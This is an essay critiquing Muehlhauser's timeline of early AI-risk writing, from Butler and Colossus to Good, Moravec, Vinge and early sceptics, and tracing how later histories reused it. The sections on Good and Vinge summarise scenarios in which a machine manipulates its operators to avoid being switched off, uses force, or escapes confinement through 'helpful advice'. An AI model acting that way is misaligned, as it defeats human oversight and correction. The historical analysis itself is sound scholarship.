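Muehlhauser summarises D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) as an arms race in machine intelligence between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ends when one of the rival computers improves itself until it can rule the world. This is a poor description of the plot. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) recounts that the Americans build Colossus to respond automatically to a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union announces a similar computer, Guardian, only after the president has put Colossus in charge. Kirkus Reviews (1967) likewise described the Soviet machine as a discovery that confirms the fears of Colossus's creator.

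The two computers link themselves into a single machine despite the American team's efforts to prevent it, and that machine rules because it controls the world's nuclear weapons. The two governments had already handed those weapons over, so the novel is more about delegation than self-improvement.

The novel's plot does contain a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level of world order. But it fits perverse instantiation just as well, so Muehlhauser could have listed the novel beside Williamson's story. In a line from the film version, quoted in the magazine Strange Horizons, Colossus explains that its makers' aim was to prevent war and that "This objective is now attained."

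Muehlhauser says that Cade "argued the same thing" in 1966, but only Cade gives an argument. Cade expected that any nation able to build a machine with superhuman intelligence would use it for major policy decisions. Its leaders would get worse decisions if they restricted the machine's information, but would effectively surrender control to it if they didn't. A nation that surrendered control would come to dominate the world, so its rivals would have to do the same or be dominated. Cade concluded that the whole Earth would come under "a single supreme central authority".

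This explains well why leaders might give up control even if none of them wanted to. It is less convincing on the last step, to a single authority, because if several nations all hand power to machines of similar ability, the result could be a lasting balance between them. Jones gets from rivalry to a single authority by having his two machines merge, but he does not argue that real ones would. The quotation from Cade therefore supports the first half of Muehlhauser's heading, on the arms race, better than the claim that a singleton is "likely".

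### Good on motives, the off switch and ethics

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, a wide-ranging forecast, Good (1970) returned to the ultraintelligent machine and proposed an association to study its dangers. He reasoned that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be so large that people should start thinking about it. He hoped they would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In the companion post, Muehlhauser wrote that no such association existed until 1991 or 2000, depending on whether one counts the Extropians' institute or his own. According to a LessWrong comment, no article cited Good's paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012. This is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's picture of ideas passing from person to person.

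Good also considered the suggestion that people could switch the machine off. He replied that it could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and advise that they be well paid. It could then replace the operators with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

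Good's passage, written seven years before Ryan's novel appeared, fits two of the labels Muehlhauser gave the novel better than the novel does. Good's machine protects itself from being switched off, and it shifts from giving helpful advice to using force as its position improves. But Good assumed that the machine would try to stay on, and did not argue that machines with very different goals would do the same.

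The last idea in the 1970 entry is "'pointless' optimization". Good imagined that machines might replace people and continue a complex society with nobody there to be interested in it. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, this would be a "zombie world" with a utility of zero. Good was asking whether anyone would be there to experience anything, whereas Muehlhauser's word "optimization" suggests a machine that relentlessly pursues a worthless goal. Good also thought the zombie world preferable to many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery and total utility had been negative. Muehlhauser quotes this judgement, but a reader who saw only his heading would assume that Good was describing a disaster.

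In 1982 Good considered how to make a machine ethical when philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years. He wrote that one approach, building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems, "cannot be ruled out". Muehlhauser puts this slightly more strongly in his heading, where he writes that we "may need to" do so.

The proposal assumes that greater intelligence would help with ethics. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later made a similar assumption explicit with the phrase "To the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Another problem is that people would have to trust the machine to answer honestly before they had its advice on how to make it trustworthy. Good's own 1970 machine used its advice to take control.

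Good made a more practical suggestion in 1982, which Muehlhauser quotes in the companion post but leaves out of the timeline. People would give a machine many examples of behaviour that others had called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and the machine would work out one or more consistent general theories from them. This approach at least starts from human judgements, but it would also copy their mistakes.

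### Moravec's case for pressing ahead

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, accepted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but thought that "we have very little choice" about building them. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster will strike sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable culture can deal with more of these dangers. Since the biggest disasters are also the rarest, he thought a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever", meaning a chance greater than zero.

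The mathematics behind this is sound. Suppose a culture faces a 10 percent risk of destruction every century. Its chance of surviving ten centuries is about 35 percent, its chance of surviving fifty is about 0.5 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If growth instead halves the risk each century, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent.

This is a reason to build the machines eventually, but hardly a reason to hurry. Suppose that building them now carries a 30 percent risk of extinction, and that a century of safety research would cut this to 10 percent. If other dangers carry a 10 percent risk over that century, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, compared with 70 percent for building the machines now. These numbers are invented, but Moravec's conclusion depends on figures of this kind, and the quoted passage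 gives none.

In his heading, Muehlhauser writes that we may need to rush toward AI "so we can use it" against other threats. Moravec himself writes about the survival of a culture. A culture of machines could survive without any people, so his argument does not by itself show that humans would benefit.

### Vinge on confinement

The timeline's last entry, for Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), is about physically confining a superintelligence. Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who thought people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes with only limited data access to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He said the prisoner would surely find a way out over a period of years.

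At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner last little more than five minutes for the masters. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster "weakly superhuman". He expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from ours much as ours differs from a dog's, so the thought experiment covers only the easier case for the masters. It also assumes that a way out exists. If the masters ignored every message, extra time would not free the prisoner, but they would also have no use for the prisoner.

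In the version of Vinge's argument that Muehlhauser quotes, the prisoner escapes by offering "helpful advice". Good had described a machine using the same method in 1970, and Wiener had explained in 1960 why people cannot supervise a much faster machine. Vinge combined the two points and applied them to a machine that its makers had isolated.

The timeline leaves out that he also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous model. Cade had described the same pressure in 1966, arguing that a government could limit its machine's information only by accepting worse decisions.

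## How the timeline was criticised and used

Less than three hours after Muehlhauser posted the timeline, a LessWrong user called Dmytry accused him of cherry-picking. Dmytry said the list left out everyone who doubted "foom", the forum's slang for a very fast intelligence explosion, and everyone who doubted the "scary idea", the Singularity Institute's view that advanced AI would probably end in catastrophe unless its makers took great care. Dmytry thought the doubters were the vast majority of people "even remotely qualified". Muehlhauser replied in the comments under *AI Risk & Opportunity*, asking who had criticised either idea before 1993.

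Dmytry answered by asking who had criticised the idea of God before theists started promoting it. People rarely write refutations of an idea that nobody is promoting, so a search for early critics would find few even if almost everyone disagreed. Muehlhauser repeated that his list ended in 1993 and asked for examples. Another commenter urged Dmytry to take the question as sincere, because Muehlhauser could only add critics who had written something. Dmytry had mentioned Hanson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but nobody in the thread named a work from before 1993.

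Muehlhauser later found some support for Dmytry's argument in his 2016 study of past AI forecasts. He noted that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no view on how fast the field would advance towards human-level machines. He thought it possible that most early researchers were more doubtful than the famous optimists but had less motive to write about it. Even an honestly compiled list of written warnings has the same bias. Some people did, however, criticise the warnings in print before 1993.

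### Critics before 1993

Butler was arguably the first, since he contradicted his own letter in 1865. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, is a fuller answer to Muehlhauser's question. He replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's paper. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what someone put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

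However, Wiener's examples do not depend on a machine having a will. His war-game machine causes a disaster by following its rules exactly. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" could also lead to harm, because a programmer can specify a goal and a method for deriving steps towards it without foreseeing the steps. Checkers programs were already beating the people who wrote them, although every move followed from the code.

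The choice Samuel posed at the end, between magic and mechanical people, was also less forceful than he supposed, since some of his colleagues would happily have chosen mechanical people. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said at a 1961 panel discussion that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly.

Samuel's reply directly disputes the danger and was published 33 years before the timeline ends, so it deserved at least a cross-reference. Muehlhauser could have argued that it was not novel, because Wiener had already described "nothing comes out that was not put in" as a common belief, but Samuel's account of where a machine's apparent intentions come from was more specific than that. The timeline had no entry to attach the reply to, because Muehlhauser had also left out Wiener's paper.

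Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a more hopeful paper that Wiener had written in 1952. He thought Wiener had been too complacent then, believing that computers would always be severely limited and mistaking difficult tasks for impossible ones. Samuel called Wiener's later concern "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. Unlike Samuel's 1960 argument, this one relies on experience. That experience is evidence against any fear that the computers of the 1960s and 1970s would do great harm, but it is little evidence about machines that can outthink their operators, because nobody had built one.

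Shannon is a more doubtful example of an early critic. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes at length in the 2016 study, Shannon asked what people would do if machines became smarter than they are and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the day and the difficulty of programming general problems, he answered that people would not reach that bridge for a long time, "if we ever have to cross it at all". His reasons concern the timing of a takeover and do not suggest that smarter machines would be safe. He also warned in the article that technological prophecies are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. Muehlhauser could have excluded the remark about takeover as a forecast, but it makes Shannon a partial critic of the kind Muehlhauser had asked for in 2012.

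Two better-known sceptics, Mortimer Taube and Hubert Dreyfus, do not answer his question, because they doubted AI's progress rather than its danger. Taube, a librarian, argued in a 1961 book that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. By this theorem, any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Muehlhauser objected that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, and stopped reading after four chapters.

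He thought much better of Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and judged his criticisms largely correct. Taube's argument implied that a dangerous machine intelligence was impossible, and Dreyfus's implied that it was further off than the optimists thought. But Muehlhauser's study doesn't describe either man discussing what a superintelligence would do. Including either would also have been inconsistent with leaving out Turing's 1950 paper.

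Many more people may have doubted the danger without ever writing about it. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that many computer scientists dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". But the article is unreliable. It calls Turing "Ronald", and Marvin Minsky denied making a famous prediction that it attributed to him.

Dmytry's charge was therefore partly right. Muehlhauser doesn't seem to have hidden any critics he knew of, and he asked for names. But a reader of the timeline would assume that nobody had answered the early warnings, although a leading computer scientist had answered one within months.

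### Later histories that drew on it

LessWrong's own reference page on the subject openly relies on Muehlhauser's work. According to pedrochaves, in *History of AI Risk Thought*, the page is a summary based on the "AI Risk and Opportunity" series. It is a narrative and includes Campbell's "The Machine", which is in the companion post but not the timeline, so the companion was probably the more important source. Several of its statements differ from the timeline:

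| Subject | LessWrong's history page | The timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Expected in 1950 that machines would converse like people | Expected in 1951 that machines would take control |
| Good's first explicit warning | 1970 | 1959 |
| Vinge's essay and novel | The idea popularised in 1992, the novel in 1993 | The novel in 1992, the essay in 1993 |
| First novel about the existential risk of self-improving AI | Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* | *Colossus* (1966) has a self-improving computer that takes control |
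| Von Neumann and Good | Good "based his work" on von Neumann's speculations | Von Neumann had a precursor idea |

The change to Good's date is the most serious, because his 1959 report had already raised the possibility of human extermination. The page also replaces Turing's warning with a prediction about conversation, a kind of claim Muehlhauser deliberately excluded.

The last row of the table is one example of how pedrochaves turned Muehlhauser's order of dates into a chain of influence. The page also says that science fiction writers, "most notably" Čapek, picked up Butler's idea, but gives no evidence that Čapek had read Butler. It repeats the timeline's largest omission by not mentioning Wiener.

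A later and much longer chronology, *Timeline of AI safety*, drew on Muehlhauser's list more directly. Its entries for Butler, von Neumann, Jones, Cade, Lukasiewicz and Ryan all cite the same source, which is almost certainly his timeline, because the Ryan entry quotes his plot summary almost word for word. The chronology also repeats his weakest labels, including "convergent instrumental subgoals" for P-1's behaviour.

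The later chronology improved on Muehlhauser's timeline elsewhere. It includes Wiener's 1960 paper and correctly describes the two computers in *Colossus* as cooperating. It also gives the title of Cade's book, *Other Worlds Than Ours*, which was missing from Muehlhauser's reference list, although it gives the author's name as "Cecil Maxwell". Its first entry is the story of the Golem of Chełm, which it dates to 1630–1650, more than two centuries before Butler. The golem is an artificial servant that follows instructions literally and, in one version, crushes its maker.

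One of Muehlhauser's most useful corrections was to trace the idea of an intelligence explosion back to Good's 1959 report, but both of these histories still credit it to Good's 1965 paper.

### Links and other routes to the same authors

The copy of *AI Risk & Opportunity* on GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, lists ten forum posts and comments from 2012 to 2022 that link to the timeline. Of the five posts, Muehlhauser wrote two, including the index to his series, and the other three come from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One of the group's sessions was about the treacherous turn, so readers of Bostrom's book could follow a link back to Ryan's novel as the idea's first appearance.

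Muehlhauser made the most substantial use of the history in his other post, *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*. He wrote it in September 2012 because he worried that readers would think Yudkowsky's essays more original than they were. He divided earlier works on the intelligence explosion and machine ethics into three groups: those Yudkowsky had cited, such as Williamson's story and Good's 1965 paper; those Yudkowsky had probably read but not cited, including Minsky's afterword; and those he probably hadn't read, including Good's 1970 paper and works by Cade, Versenyi and Lukasiewicz.

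This partly supplies the information about who had read whom that the timeline lacks. It is also evidence that people reached some of these ideas separately, which Muehlhauser had hoped the history would help to estimate. But people who have not read each other may still share a source. Lukasiewicz echoed Good's 1965 paper, which Yudkowsky had read, so any agreement between Lukasiewicz and Yudkowsky may come from Good. The groups are also partly guesswork, since Muehlhauser wrote "probably" even though he worked with Yudkowsky and could have asked him.

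Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, kept a copy of the timeline printed on 31 May 2016. That September, Muehlhauser listed a "Muehlhauser (2012)", probably the timeline, among the sources for a study he wrote for the organisation. This shows that he still found his own list useful, but it is weak evidence that the timeline influenced anyone else.

A LessWrong discussion from February 2020, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks?*, is a better test because it opened with the kind of question the timeline could answer. The questioner wondered why nobody had written a book like *Superintelligence* in the 1950s. One comment linked to the timeline, but the longest quotations from Turing and Good came from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. His Turing quotation has the same gap in the middle as Muehlhauser's and also stops just before Turing mentions Butler. But it starts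 several sentences earlier, so Alexander can't have taken all of it from the timeline.

A commenter in the same discussion quoted a work that Muehlhauser had missed, *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. One of its characters predicts an arms race in which each side builds ever larger electronic brains to plan its strategy. A parliament that stops to debate a brain's demands may lose the lead, so parliamentary decisions eventually disappear. Cade made essentially the same argument seven years later. Lem's character avoids Cade's doubtful last step, a single authority, and instead predicts that the race will end with two machines playing an eternal game with people as pawns.

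GreaterWrong's list covers only links between forums, so it can't show whether books or journals cite the timeline. There were other ways to find the same authors. Turing and Wiener had both referred to Butler. In the early 1980s, Time's *The Mind in the Machine* traced the fear of machines from *Erewhon* to Čapek and Asimov. In 2013 Jonah Sinick introduced LessWrong readers to Wiener in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, which readers could not have found through the timeline.

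The academic histories also differ from Muehlhauser's list. Taylor and Dorin discuss the 1929 story "Automata", which he did not include, and the title of *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) starts the history with Turing rather than Butler. Of the material the timeline shares with *Superintelligence*, Muehlhauser clearly borrowed at least the labels from Bostrom. One LessWrong user recalled a workshop about the book held after a conference in 2011, the year before the timeline.

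Butler's letter has since reached a far larger audience. The technology site Ars Technica covered it in January 2025, after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shared it on social media. An extract in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* says Butler "later came to publicly embrace his position", but leaves out his 1865 reversal and his apology to Darwin.

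### What the age of an idea can prove

People have used these early authors both to defend the worry about AI and to dismiss it. Some LessWrong readers wanted to use them to make the worry seem respectable. In a comment under *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, one organiser of local meetups feared that half of all newcomers would think the group was "some wacko internet cult". A suggested remedy was to introduce the subject through Turing and Good, who had worked together on breaking the German Enigma code.

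The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a more serious argument of this kind in 2016, citing Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky. In a passage quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, they say that the risk comes from deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. They write that Wiener stated this problem clearly in 1960 and that "we still have not solved it".

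The timeline is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no serious scientist ever worried about AI. It is much weaker as evidence that the danger is real, because Samuel and Shannon, who did not share the worry, were serious scientists too. Dmytry's complaint matters most here, since a list of eminent people who worried can't show what eminent people in general believed, and readers still have to judge Wiener's reasons on their merits.

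*The Original AI Doomer*, from the newsletter Pessimists Archive, uses Wiener for the opposite purpose, presenting him as an early alarmist whose prophecies, like Butler's, "didn't come true". It quotes an essay he drafted in 1949 at the request of *The New York Times*, which rejected two drafts. In the essay, Wiener predicted that factories with almost no employees would cause mass unemployment, and warned that machines would do what people asked for even when people should have asked for something else.

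The factory prediction did fail, at least for several decades. In 1981 Samuel wrote that the automatic factory was still not fully realised. But in his larger warning, Wiener gave no date and said the catastrophe would come nearer *if* machines became more efficient and operated at a higher psychological level. Butler expected machines to overtake people "in the course of ages", so 160 years without a takeover hardly refutes him. Good's dates for the intelligence explosion are a much better example of failed prophecy.

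"Alarmist" is also a crude description of Wiener. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the interviewer asked him whether computers would get the upper hand. Wiener agreed that there was a danger if people were not realistic, and said it was "essentially intellectual laziness", because many people did not understand what machines could and couldn't do.

A reader of Pessimists Archive drew the opposite conclusion, that such a long history of concern suggests the concern is well founded. But fears can last for centuries without good reasons. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as examples of an ancient fear that people's own devices would destroy them, though neither story is evidence about computers.

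When a LessWrong user posted the 1847 passage about the calculator, another reader took it as a reason to doubt that machines were about to surpass people. If someone could already imagine this in 1847, the thought that it is near may be better evidence about people than about machines. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that somebody publishes a warning in 95 percent of decades when such machines really are close and in 90 percent of other decades. A new warning then multiplies the odds that the machines are close by only 95/90, or about 1.06. The old passage is a reason to ignore the mere existence of warnings, but it does not make the event less likely or affect other kinds of evidence, such as measurements of what machines can do.

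In *AI Doomerism in 1879*, Gross (2025) describes similar worries in George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, whose narrator fears that automation will overtake human ability and cause it to waste away. One commenter argued that if people could make the case for AI doom in the nineteenth century, then present-day belief that doom is likely can't depend mainly on the technical details of modern AI. Others replied that the old reasoning shows only that the danger is possible, and that later evidence can make it more or less probable.

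Nineteenth-century authors often reached the same conclusion as modern ones for different reasons, which weakens the commenter's argument. Butler and Good both thought that machines might overtake people, but Butler relied on an analogy with natural selection, while Good argued that machines could design better machines. Refuting Butler's analogy would not refute Good's argument.
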